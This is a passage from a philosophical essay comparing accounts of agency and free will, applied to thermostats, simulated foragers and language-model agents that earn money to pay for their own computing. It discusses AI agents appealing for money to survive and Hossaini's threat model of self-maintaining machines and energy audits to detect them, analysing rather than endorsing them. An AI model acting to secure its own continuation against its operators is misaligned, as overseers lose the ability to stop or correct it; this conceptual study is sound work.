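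Copies cause a more practical problem. If somebody trains a second program to imitate the learning forager move for move, Butlin denies that the imitator is an agent, because its own training took no account of where moves lead. If somebody copies the learning forager's file instead, the original's learning still explains what the copy does, so the copy is presumably an agent. But the original's learning also explains what the imitator does, though slightly less directly. It is hard to see why that difference should decide which program is an agent, especially for someone who has to judge whether either program is safe.

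### Profiles instead of a single test

Dung's response to these disputes is to stop looking for one property. He describes agency along five dimensions, on which systems can differ separately. He did not discuss these four systems, but his definitions suggest roughly these scores:

| Dimension | Thermostat | Fixed forager | Learning forager | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking or maintaining some state | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal, or high if it works out the value of outcomes | At least minimal |
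| Autonomy: starting activity unprompted, and learning | Minimal | Minimal | High if it can develop new goals | Depends on its scheduling software and memory |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without help | High | Low, since its world is virtual | Low | Moderate, since it can send emails but needs people to pay |
| Planning: learned pursuit of later benefits | None | None | Minimal | Higher |
| Intentionality: having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | None | None | None | Disputed |

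The last dimension, acting for reasons, is more demanding than Davidson's account. Dung cites Butlin's 2023 argument that some reinforcement learners already act for reasons, because they model their world and choose actions by their expected results. Dung counts that ability as a high form of goal-directedness. For him, acting for reasons in the fullest sense also requires the ability to recognise one's reasons as reasons, then endorse or reject them.

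On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The learning forager therefore has more agency than the fixed one. But it doesn't have more than the thermostat, which scores higher on efficacy because it changes the temperature of a real room. The same forager program would gain agency if somebody put it in a robot. Dung accepts this kind of result, and concludes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move little but their eyes, have diminished agency. Many people would say that such patients have lost the means to act on their goals but that their agency is intact. If that is right, efficacy measures a system's power and belongs in a separate account.

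The choice of dimensions is also open to argument. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list seven in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), a University of Michigan working paper that they updated in July 2026. These are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these, and a thermostat presumably does little better. A sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle has some of them to a low but real degree, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

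Chai and Railton hold that the main thing language-model agents lack is control over their final goals. An agent asked to buy a cinema ticket may check reviews and showing times without being told to, but a person still chose to go to the cinema. Animals and people can change their final goals as well as their plans. By that standard, an agent told to earn enough to cover its costs also lacks this control, because a person chose its goal.

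Some researchers treat responsiveness to instructions as a sign of agency. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes a scale of "persuadability", which measures how much effort it takes to get a system to do something. On this scale, a system has more agency the less detailed its instructions need to be. The language-model agent ranks very high because one sentence can keep it working for weeks. People who want machines to act for themselves usually see dependence on instructions as a defect. The two views are compatible if the scale measures how much of the work a system can do for itself, not who chose the work.

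People can't tell from a profile how to treat a system, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think this is a serious gap. People rely on machines but trust agents, and they adjust their own behaviour accordingly. For example, the owner of a cat that knocks over mugs learns to put the mugs away. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore defend a threshold for agency. An agent's actions and the goals it forms must always reflect its own history, abilities and surroundings, and must in turn change them. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet this threshold, but thought that a design combining a memory of its own experiences with tools for acting on the world might.

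Dung also sets a threshold, minimal goal-directedness, below which nothing counts as an agent. But bacteria and chess programs meet it, so it can't be used to decide whether to trust a machine with a bank account. The threshold that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose would distinguish between systems more usefully, although whether a system "reflects its own history" is a matter of degree. Adam and Eve, the two Spore.fun agents, posted opposite opinions after two weeks of different conversations. The threshold doesn't establish whether that is enough history to make those opinions their own.

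### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement can settle whether a system has agency until an observer has made some choices. They work mainly at Google DeepMind and start from a common definition, on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. Each of these four conditions depends on a choice:

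1. *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a learning program, the boundary may include its random-number generator or leave it out.
2. *Source of action.* A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall. In less obvious cases, the answer depends on which causes an investigator includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own method.
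3. *Goal.* Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sends the same signal fits the goal of sending that signal, so an observer needs a rule for deciding which goals are meaningful.
4. *Adaptation.* A trained forager moves differently in different situations but always makes the same move in the same situation. It is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in its habits does.

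Abel and colleagues call these choices, taken together, a reference frame. Whether the thermostat and the fixed forager count as adapting at all depends on the last choice. The learning forager counts as adapting on either standard as long as it keeps learning.

For the language-model agent, where the system's boundary is drawn matters most. The model alone has fixed weights and does nothing until it receives a prompt. With its memory and scheduling software included, the system starts its own work and changes over time. A wider boundary could also include the users who buy its tokens. The iLands agents largely paid their own way only if those users count as part of the system. Some disagreements about whether an AI supports itself may therefore come from drawing the boundary in different places.

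The choices that define a frame need not be arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues claim they are. People have to decide where a mountain ends, but some boundaries are unreasonable, and the mountain exists under every reasonable one. Similarly, perhaps every reasonable frame counts a person, but not a rock, as an agent. Abel and colleagues leave room for this in their detailed claims, where they assert only that many systems, or nearly all, are classified differently in different frames. Physics also has rules for converting speeds between frames, but Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency. They admit that they have not defined frames mathematically and that it is unclear how to choose a good one. Until somebody works that out, the useful part of their argument is that anyone who claims a machine has agency should state the boundary and the standard of adaptation behind the claim.

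### The verdicts compared

Most of these verdicts apply a view to a system that its author did not discuss:

| View | Thermostat | Fixed forager | Learning forager | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | No. It has no beliefs or desires | No. Its information serves a single rule | Probably not, though one with a separate map comes closer | Perhaps, if its stored sentences are beliefs and desires and cause what it does |
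| Dennett | Barely. Its design predicts it as well | Barely, for the same reason | Yes. A goal sums up thousands of learned moves | Yes, as far as its behaviour is consistent |
| Butlin | No. It does not learn | No. The designer supplied the rule | Yes. It learns which moves lead to later rewards | Probably, if its training included tasks with many steps |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | No. It has no history that matters | No. Its past changes nothing | Partly. Its past shapes its moves but not its goal | Not with the models of 2024. A memory that changed its goals would help |
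| Dung | Minimally. It maintains a state | Minimally. It seeks food | More than the fixed forager, because it learns | Yes, with more planning than the others |
| Abel and colleagues | Depends on whether switching counts as adapting | Depends on the same choice | Yes on many frames while it is learning | Depends mainly on the boundary |

The largest gap between neighbouring columns is between the two foragers, although they may behave identically on an ordinary day. Letting a machine learn would do more to qualify it as an agent on most of these views than giving it a more elaborate rule.

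### What a survival goal adds

The learning forager received a reward for eating. If its designer had rewarded it for moving stones instead, or for each step it survived, Butlin's verdict would be the same, because he judges agency by how the forager learned, regardless of what it learned to pursue. A hard-coded survival rule would not help it qualify as an agent by his criterion.

For Davidson, wanting to survive is one desire among many, and wanting to paint would be an equally good reason for acting. Dung holds that agency can come from evolution, design or some other source. He counts all living things as minimally goal-directed because they protect themselves, but a chess program also qualifies because it tries to capture a queen. Having to survive might indirectly raise a system's scores for agency, since a machine that has to last for months has more use for planning than one that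 runs for a minute, but any other long project would have the same effect.

On Dennett's view, survival has a small advantage over other goals. Nearly everything that happens to a creature affects its chances of survival, so "it wants to stay alive" can predict behaviour in many different situations. But the predictions have to be correct, and this one would have been a poor guide to the iLands agent that studied architecture until it went dormant. "It wants to study architecture" would have predicted that agent's behaviour better. The language-model agent that earns money to cover its costs is harder to judge, because "it wants to survive" and "it follows its instructions" predict the same emails. They would predict different behaviour if the operator told it to stop earning and spend the rest of its balance.

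Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil come closest to denying that survival matters for agency. They don't count a single-celled organism as an agent, even though it keeps itself alive, because its reactions to things like light seem to depend on its species rather than on what it has learned as an individual. On their view, a machine with a built-in drive to survive would not be an agent either until its own experience began to shape what it did.

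Choosing a frame of reference for a system that has to survive still requires somebody to decide which of the things it needs belong inside its boundary. If the boundary enclosed everything the system needs to keep running, the iLands users would be inside the agents they paid for, which few people would accept.

Chai and Railton use survival to explain why agency evolved, but they don't make it part of what agency is. On their account, the earliest agents had to find what they needed to live and reproduce, and acting and learning from the results helped them do it. A machine could have the same abilities and use them for something else. The main opponents of this view hold that only a system that maintains itself can have goals of its own.

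## Whether goals must come from keeping oneself alive

On the self-maintenance view, a bacterium has goals of its own because it must keep producing itself or cease to exist. Its proteins and membrane wear out, and it has to find energy and materials to replace them, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. Nothing is good or bad for a chess program in this way. Its users may mind when it loses, but the program is the same afterwards. The philosopher Hans Jonas made the basic point in the 1960s that a living thing continues to exist only by doing something.

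Ball (2023) writes in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution* that many theorists regard self-maintenance as an agent's ultimate goal. He says a programmed robot has only "pseudo-agency" because its goal comes from its designer.

### Kauffman's work cycle

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman noted that people say a bacterium swimming towards sugar is going to get food, although it is a physical system and physics describes only events, not actions. In *Molecular autonomous agents* (2003), he asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf. He tentatively answered that it must reproduce itself and be able to perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

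A work cycle links a process that happens by itself to one that doesn't. In an engine, hot gas expands and drives a piston without help, but something has to push the piston back before the gas can expand again. Gears make these steps happen in the right order. A cell builds its own equivalent of the gears. It uses energy to make a membrane and enzymes, which channel later releases of energy into useful work. Some of that work makes more membrane and enzymes, until the cell has built a rough copy of itself.

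As an illustration, Kauffman designed a hypothetical chemical agent in which a six-unit strand of DNA joins two three-unit pieces to make another strand like itself. Breaking down an energy-rich molecule drives this reaction further than it would otherwise go, and energy from light then restores the molecule. Chemists had already made self-copying molecules and molecular motors but not yet combined them.

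It seems generous to call this mixture an agent, since it neither seeks nor avoids anything. Kauffman later added conditions, including a boundary and responses that distinguish food from poison. He also points out that definitions are useful or useless, not true or false. So his definition can't settle whether a machine could have goals of its own, though it can suggest where to look.

### Three conditions

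In 2009 Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, proposed three conditions that do not include reproduction:

1. *Individuality.* The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody groups them together, whereas a cell makes the membrane that encloses it.
2. *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is the source of the interaction, in the sense that it can change how it engages with its surroundings. It need not supply the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with small movements.
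3. *Normativity.* The system regulates the interaction by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet can't fail to obey gravity.

They apply the conditions to particular interactions:

| Interaction | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas filling a container | No | No | No | No |
| Water or sugar passing into a cell by osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it helps the cell | No |
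| A person's hand shaking from Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A mother cat warming her kitten (the kitten) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person with Parkinson's disease is still an agent when she picks up a cup.

All three conditions follow from one kind of organisation, a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The system's norms come from what the network needs to continue. The system is an agent when it adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help keep the network going.

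If this is right, an observer discovers an agent's boundary rather than choosing it, contrary to what Abel and colleagues say about frames of reference. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if every individual needed an observer to pick it out, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. This is a good reason to think that some boundaries exist without anyone choosing them. Some choice remains, though, because they admit that it is often up to the modeller whether a change counts as the system regulating an interaction or as part of the interaction itself.

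They also hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention being alive, and she uses them to consider whether groups and combinations of humans and machines can be agents. Habits might maintain themselves too. Someone who runs every morning stays fit enough to enjoy running, and her enjoyment leads her to run again the next day. If she misses too many mornings, the habit ends. So a norm could come from something that maintains itself and still not be a norm of survival.

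### Reasons of one's own

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell defines agency as an entity's capacity to act in the world for reasons of its own. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, he says that all living organisms can be genuine causes of what they do, whether or not they have anything like human beliefs. His account therefore differs from Davidson's, though the definition sounds similar. In the essay's example of a hare chased by a fox, genes may make the hare cautious, but the hare itself determines whether it darts left or right by combining what it sees with what it has learned.

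Mitchell distrusts definitions that sort everything into agents and non-agents. Potter's thesis *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), which Mitchell supervised, also treats agency as a matter of degree. Someone who steals bread to feed a family and someone who steals it for fun both choose to steal, but the first has less control over the situation. Similarly, a machine's reasons might be partly its own.

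Some philosophers doubt that calling organisms agents adds anything to biology. Samir Okasha says "agency" often seems to be just a fancy word for an organism's ability to respond flexibly, which biologists have always known about. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program" in 2025. DiFrisco accepts that organisms have goals, but says those goals come from natural selection. He thinks nobody can test the claim that an organism devises its own goals unless the organism can report on its mental states.

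That exception makes machines hard to judge. Unlike a bacterium, a language-model agent can report reasons, but because it is trained on human writing, it will describe them at length whether or not it has any.

### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Mitchell's definition leaves open what makes a reason an organism's own. Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna, thinks that self-production does, and that algorithms therefore can't be agents. His argument in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* goes roughly as follows:

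1. An agent sets its own goals. A program that pursues goals somebody gave it acts on that person's behalf.
2. A system can set its own goals only if it produces itself. An organism does, and its goal of staying alive comes from this.
3. An algorithm doesn't produce itself. People supply its instructions, its objective and the computer it runs on. It can sit in storage indefinitely and then run as well as before, so it never has to work to persist.
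4. A robot body doesn't change this, because computers keep software separate from hardware. In a cell the two are inseparable. Genes code for the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains.
5. An algorithm exists in a "small world", where its code and data define every problem in advance. An organism lives in a large world and first has to work out what is relevant to it. It can do this because some things matter to its survival.
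6. Algorithms are therefore not agents, and making them larger or training them on more data won't help.

Of the steps in Jaeger's 2023 argument, the fifth has been weakened most by later events. The agent that emailed Rob Pike had a goal of kindness that hardly defined a problem, yet it worked out what to do. Jaeger could reply that the agent got its sense of what was relevant from human writing, but people also learn what counts as kind from other people. The step's remaining claim, that nothing matters to the agent, depends on the second step.

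Jaeger's argument depends mostly on the second step. He explains well how a cell can have needs that nobody gave it, but he also has to show that there is no other way to acquire goals of one's own. On Butlin's account, for example, the learning forager acquires goals by learning what its moves lead to. Jaeger would presumably object that the designer chose the forager's reward, but if goals with an outside origin don't count as one's own, people's goals don't count either.

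### A forager that has to repair itself

The forager fails Jaeger's test. Its energy is a number that the simulator keeps. When the number reaches 0, the simulator stops running the forager's controller, but the program is undamaged, and someone could set the number back to 100 and restart the program. Eating raises the number without rebuilding any part of the program. The forager would still fail the test if it slowed down when its energy was low, in the spirit of Man and Damasio.

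The forager also fails the third condition. Barandiaran and colleagues state that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency. This applies to both a reward for each step survived and a homeostatic set point of 70. Although this view gives survival a special standing, it does not support the idea that a designer can create agency by writing "survive" into a program, because that instruction is also a norm from outside.

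A designer could get closer by making the program itself wear out. Suppose the controller consists of 50 rules, and the simulator erases one at random every 10 steps. The forager can rewrite a missing rule using 5 units of energy. Repairs use an average of 0.5 units per step on top of the 1 unit the forager already uses, so it needs a meal about every 13 steps instead of every 20. Two of the rules carry out repairs, and each can restore the other. If the forager skips repairs for 50 steps to save energy, it loses five rules, perhaps including some it uses to find food.

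The forager now needs food to make repairs, and the repairs preserve the rules it uses to find food, so its parts depend on one another much as the 2009 definition requires. Barandiaran and colleagues hope that a finished definition will apply to simulations as well as to physical systems, so they may not object in principle to counting such a forager as an agent.

Jaeger accepts that programs can imitate self-production, and notes that researchers have long known how to do it in cellular automata, grids of cells that update by fixed rules. But he would object that no algorithm can capture everything a living system might do, and he cites mathematical arguments for this. Even if those arguments are sound, an incomplete simulation of an organism could still have enough of its organisation to be an agent. Jaeger counts bacteria as agents even though they can't do most of what mammals can.

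### Whether the material matters

A functionalist holds that whether a system has a mind, or is an agent, depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. Jaeger seems to leave room for this view when he writes that living matter is distinguished by "organization rather than composition". If organisation is what counts, it isn't obvious why the self-repairing forager couldn't have the right kind.

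He can answer that the forager's organisation is only a description inside a computer. Somebody had to add the rule that erases its instructions, whereas a cell decays without anyone arranging it. The computer's memory, its power supply and the people who look after them are what actually keep the program in existence. The functionalist can reply that the bacterium didn't arrange the laws of chemistry, and that inside the simulation the erasures are as unavoidable as decay is for a cell.

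The disagreement is over whether agency requires a particular physical process, in which case no simulation can have it, or only the right organisation. A simulated fire doesn't warm the room because heat requires the physical process, but a simulated calculator really does add because addition requires only the right organisation. Jaeger makes a good case that metabolism is like heat, since simulated food doesn't nourish anything, but he needs a separate argument that having goals also requires a particular physical process.

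He also rejects pancomputationalism, the claim that every physical process is a computation, but functionalism doesn't depend on that claim. Even if rivers and rocks compute nothing, a program might still have the organisation that produces agency.

### Machines that maintain themselves

Another reply is that agents must maintain themselves, but that some machines will do so. In 2003, Kauffman expected that people would probably construct autonomous agents in the coming decades by joining self-copying molecules to molecular motors. This hardly conflicts with Jaeger's view that general intelligence, if it is ever created, will come from a biological laboratory.

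Robots are a harder case. Jaeger thinks they would need software that can generate its own hardware, and materials far more flexible than today's. Some circuits let software rearrange their connections, but only within limits fixed in advance. Still, self-production comes in degrees. A robot that fits a spare wheel from a shelf maintains itself a little, and one that makes the wheel from scrap metal maintains itself more. Animals don't make everything they need either. Humans, for instance, have to get vitamin C from food. Requiring machines to produce themselves without outside help would be stricter than anything people require of organisms.

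Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, considers such machines a more immediate danger than superintelligence. He compares them to zebra mussels, an invasive species that does great damage without being intelligent. He proposes engineering standards to restrict machines that take energy directly from their surroundings, and energy audits of computer networks to detect any that have emerged unnoticed.

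These precautions are sensible if such machines are possible, but Hossaini sometimes conflates gathering energy with self-production. A solar-powered lawnmower gathers its own energy but can't replace its own blade. His proposed standard would also not cover any agent that buys its computing, as the iLands agents do.

An agent that pays for its computing maintains its access to a computer, but not its own parts. The company that owns the computers replaces broken disks, and the language model doesn't wear out. When an iLands agent runs out of tokens, its memories stay where they are. If the platform deleted them instead, the agent would have more to lose, but paying its bill still wouldn't produce any part of it. PawLogic, the company behind iLands, may be a better candidate for agency than its agents, if groups can qualify. It recruits people and buys equipment to keep itself going, and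 it would fall apart if it stopped doing so.

The idea of self-maintaining habits gives an individual agent a better chance of having goals of its own. Suppose its memory drops notes it hasn't used for a month. A project then lasts only while the agent keeps working on it, and the notes from that work prompt it to continue. The iLands agent that spent its earnings on studying architecture might have had a habit of this kind. If so, its interest in architecture would have been more its own than another agent's appeals for money to survive, even though the interest led it to go dormant. But the company's press release doesn't show that its memory worked this way, and its user may have chosen architecture as its purpose.

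### Reproduction, persistence and sacrifice

Survival and reproduction usually appear together in this debate, but the case for making reproduction part of agency is weaker. An individual can be an agent without being able to reproduce. Mules are almost always sterile, yet they look for food, refuse dangerous paths and learn which people to avoid. Women likewise remain agents after menopause.

The sterile mule is a problem for Kauffman, whose definition of agency requires self-reproduction. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible* he says only that all free-living cells fit the definition, "excepting weird special cases". He could point out that a mule's cells divide, but it is the whole mule that refuses the path, and it would be odd to explain its agency by the cell divisions in its skin. In *What Is Your Question?*, Kauffman (2002) admitted that he wasn't sure of his answer. Jaeger makes the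 more limited claim that a kind of organism has to pass on its organisation to evolve. That can be true even if no individual needs offspring to act.

Persisting and spreading aren't enough for agency either, as fire shows. Heat from the flames turns wood into flammable gas, which burns and produces more heat. Sparks start new fires elsewhere. A large fire can last for weeks and cover a region, but it has no goals. Quanta Magazine and Ball make the same point about hurricanes and cyclones, which also sustain themselves on a flow of energy.

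Fire is a useful test because it nearly meets the 2009 definition. Its processes support one another and would die out separately. It also draws in the air it needs, because hot gas rises and fresh air flows in underneath. But it doesn't compensate when conditions worsen. A dying fire draws in less air, while a bacterium moving away from food changes how it swims. A thermostat does compensate, but it doesn't produce itself. Jaeger instead distinguishes organisms from fire by their use of energy to build the structures that keep them going. A candle flame, for example, doesn't make its own wick.

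By either standard, a program that copies itself across many computers would not be an agent just because it was hard to get rid of, though it might still be dangerous.

Human self-sacrifice raises a different difficulty. A hunger striker may die for the rights of people she has never met. Jaeger treats human suicide as an exception in which a person subverts the survival instinct with considerable effort. But people wouldn't normally say that the hunger striker's cause is less her own than her appetite is. If anything, overcoming hunger for the cause suggests that it matters more to her than eating does.

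Defenders of the self-maintenance view could say that she is maintaining something else, such as her identity as a person with certain commitments. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for psychological and social norms that don't serve biological survival. But almost any firm goal could then count as self-maintenance. A forager that used its last unit of energy to move the last stone would be preserving its identity as a stone-mover, and the view would no longer exclude the machines its defenders meant it to.

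It is safer to claim that a creature must maintain itself to have any goals, whatever those goals are. The hunger striker is no counterexample, because her body still repairs itself while she refuses food. But suppose doctors gradually replaced her worn-out tissues with artificial parts that needed no upkeep, until nothing in her body decayed. She would still remember the same people and argue for the same cause. If self-maintenance is always necessary, her goals would stop being her own at some point during the treatment, although neither she nor anyone who knows her could say when. If they remain hers, the need to stay alive may explain how goals first arose, but not every agent has to have it. In that case, the fact that a program never wears out would not show that it has no goals of its own.

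## Behaviour that looks free and behaviour that is free

A creature can have goals of its own without being free. A man who washes his hands forty times a day acts on a goal, but he would stop if he could. So a machine might meet every condition for agency and still not act freely. People usually judge whether something is free by watching its behaviour, which can easily mislead them.

### Why behaviour looks free

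In a 1944 paper, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel reported showing students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box with a door. They asked 34 of the students to write down what they had seen, and only one described geometrical shapes. The rest described living things, mostly people, and often saw the large triangle as a bully. The shapes had no intentions of their own and moved only because people repositioned them between frames.

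If viewers can see a bully in a triangle, they will easily see a purpose in a program that writes about running out of money. When the program is also unpredictable, its actions look like choices. A forager that always turned left would look like a mechanism, whereas one that turns left three times and then right seems to have changed its mind. But its next move is unpredictable only to someone who doesn't know the seed of its random-number generator, and whether a move is free can't depend on what an observer knows.

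Predictable behaviour can be free. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List gives the example of someone who dislikes alcohol and orders a soft drink every time. Friends can predict the order because they know the reason for it, but it is still that person's choice.

### Lloyd's Turing test for free will

Deciders also have trouble predicting themselves. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that this is why people feel free, whether or not they are.

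His argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Suppose someone wrote a predictor that could tell what any decider would do. A designer could then build a contrary forager, which runs the predictor on itself before each move and does the opposite. If the predictor's output is "left", the forager goes right. The predictor is wrong about this forager, so no predictor can be right about every decider.

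Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders that must answer within a fixed number of computing steps. Prediction is then possible, but not always quick. If the predictor always finished well within the forager's limit, the contrary forager would have time to run it and do the opposite of what it predicted. For some decisions, then, any general method of prediction takes more steps than the decider itself. A decider generally has no quicker way to find out what it will decide than to go through the decision.

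This holds even if the decider is completely deterministic. Lloyd's test consists of four questions that a decider asks itself:

1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
2. Do I decide by a kind of reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model my own behaviour and that of other deciders, at least in part?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

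A decider passes if it can truthfully answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model anything. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system comes close to passing because it manages its own memory along with everything else on the phone, and it has to run its decision procedures to determine their results.

Passing Lloyd's test shows that a decider is likely to believe it has free will, but not that the belief is true. Lloyd says people who think free will is compatible with determinism can treat his result as support for a central feature of free will, while those who disagree can treat it as an explanation of the illusion of free will. He also says a decider doesn't have to be conscious to pass.

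Lloyd's test is of little use to someone judging a machine from outside. He notes that a designer could hard-wire a simple device to answer "yes, yes, yes, no" to any four questions. He accepts this because the test is meant for deciders to use on themselves, so one that cheats deceives only itself. A language model could also give the passing answers without examining itself, because human writing about free will is full of them.

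The theorem also leaves many individual decisions easy to predict. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd's wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos, even though he studied the menu for a long time and felt that anything was possible.

### Running the same choice again

Suppose the forager has 35 units of energy and sees food five squares away on both its left and its right. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and goes left if the number is below 0.5. An experimenter saves the complete state of the program and its world, including the seed, and runs the choice 1,000 times from that state. If the numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, the forager makes the same choice every time. If they come from noise in a circuit, it goes left about 500 times.

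Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters. Incompatibilists think that nobody acts freely if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. For them, the forager's choice was not free, because with a fixed seed it could never have gone right. Compatibilists think an act can be free in a deterministic world if it comes from the agent's own reasons and nobody forces it. The 1,000 identical runs are no problem for their view, because someone with the same reasons in the same situation would normally be expected to do the same thing again. *Can AI systems have free will?* cites a survey in which almost 60% of philosophers called themselves compatibilists.

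The noisy circuit leaves the agent's future open, as incompatibilists require, but that hardly makes the agent free. Peter van Inwagen, an incompatibilist himself, imagined God replaying 1,000 times the moment when a woman decides whether to lie. If she lied in about half the replays, her decision would begin to look like a matter of chance. Lloyd makes a similar point that people who toss a coin because they can't make up their minds aren't making the decision themselves.

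In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that randomness introduces "indeterminacy, not authorship". At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a separate procedure picks one. Suppose a model gives "email" 70% and "wait" 30%. One procedure always takes the likelier option, so the model always emails. Another draws at random according to these probabilities, so the model waits about three times in ten. An operator can also raise a setting called the temperature, which evens out the probabilities. Doubling it from its standard value of 1 changes 70 and 30 to about 60 and 40. The model then waits more often, but it would be odd to say that the operator had made it freer.

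List thinks that even the forager with the fixed seed has alternatives, at the level where people describe it as an agent. The description "It has 35 units of energy and sees food on both sides" fits every possible seed, and about half of the seeds lead left, so under that description the forager can go either way until the seed is added. List argues that freedom depends on this less detailed description, because only agents make choices and the detailed description doesn't mention any agent.

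An incompatibilist will object that the forager runs on a particular random seed, and leaving the seed out of the description doesn't give the forager more than one possible future. A program that simulates coin tosses also has alternatives in List's sense. List can reply that the coin program isn't an agent, so its alternatives aren't choices. That is a fair reply, but it means that having alternatives does little to show that a system is free, and the case for its freedom must rest mostly on the other conditions.

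### What more freedom might require

Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971 that a free person has desires about her own desires. His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire. When he takes the drug he does what he wants, in a sense, but he is not free, because he acts on a desire he would rather not have. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on, and he included animals and small children.

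Suppose a forager has a drive to eat with a strength of 8 and a drive to move stones with a strength of 5. If the stronger drive always wins, the forager is a wanton. The designer then adds a monitor that favours stone-moving by halving the strength of hunger whenever the two drives conflict. Hunger drops to 4, so the forager moves a stone. The monitor takes only a few lines of code, but it has the structure of a want about the forager's wants.

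A number in a monitor may not be a want. Even if it is, the monitor's preference may be no more the forager's own than its hunger is. The philosopher Gary Watson pointed out that the same difficulty arises for people. An addict's wish to be rid of his craving may come from an advertising campaign, and he may never have asked himself whether he wants to have that wish.

The biologist Keith Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, sets six conditions:

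1. There is a self, which builds and maintains itself.
2. More than one option has some probability of happening.
3. The system has an internal way of choosing that is not merely random.
4. It generates its options from a model of itself, which predicts where each would lead.
5. It judges those options by a goal that it generates internally.
6. For "deep" free will, it has at least two levels of goals, so that it can choose what to aim at.

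Farnsworth thinks that ordinary computers could do the necessary calculations, but that robots lack the self they would also need. A Mars rover moves around unaided, but people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goal, so he still considers it an extension of them, like a very sophisticated hammer. The rover and its design team together would have the independence he requires.

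Farnsworth requires self-construction partly to answer the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argues that what people do depends on what they are like. To be ultimately responsible for their actions, they would have to be responsible for what they are like, which would require an earlier self to have chosen it, and so on without end. Farnsworth replies that an organism does make itself. But he concedes that the highest goal of any organism, including a human, always comes from natural selection, design or chance, and never from its own free choice. A cell that builds itself from inherited instructions has no more control over those instructions than the rover has over its program. Self-construction may help to define the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, but it doesn't give the agent the responsibility that Strawson thinks impossible.

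Farnsworth concludes that freedom comes in degrees, which he measures by counting the levels of goals inside the agent. A bacterium's system for swimming towards glucose scores one, because it has a goal but can't adjust how it searches. He expects most vertebrates to score at least two. By this count, the monitor might give the forager a second level, but it still wouldn't qualify as free because it doesn't build itself.

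List's conditions are easier for a machine to meet. The first is intentional agency, the capacity to pursue goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. The second is having alternative possibilities, and the third is causal control, meaning that the agent's intentions make the difference to what it does. If a forager goes left because it aims to get food, it would not have gone left without that aim, but with it would still have gone left in slightly different circumstances, such as on a floor of a different shade.

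List judges whether a system meets these conditions by looking at how people explain it. In the December 2024 version of *Can AI systems have free will?*, a system has free will only if describing it as a choosing agent is "explanatorily indispensable". This excludes a thermostat and a simple chess computer, because a mechanical description explains them just as well. The March 2025 version requires only good explanatory reasons to describe a system that way, and the abstract of the August 2025 version keeps this wording. The softer test makes the chess computer harder to exclude, because people who play against one have good reason to think of it as choosing moves in order to win, even if they could in principle explain its moves without doing so.

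List's account is meant to fit everyday judgments. A judge distinguishes a planned crime from harm done while sleepwalking, without asking whether the defendant controlled everything that formed his character. Frankfurt and Dennett both thought that an agent could act freely without alternatives. Dennett used the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other. List replies that Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to abandon his values.

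### Martela's claim about language-model agents

*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) argues that some machines already have what Martela calls functional free will. He draws on List and Dennett and considers systems that combine a language model with memory, planning and the ability to act. Neuroscience News reports that his two examples were Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Voyager sets itself tasks, such as making a tool, writes code to carry them out, and saves the code that works. Martela argues that nobody can make sense of what either does without supposing that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

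Martela does not claim that the agents are conscious or that their intentions alter the physical chain of causes. His own university, Aalto, headlined its announcement *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, leaving out the qualifier "functional".

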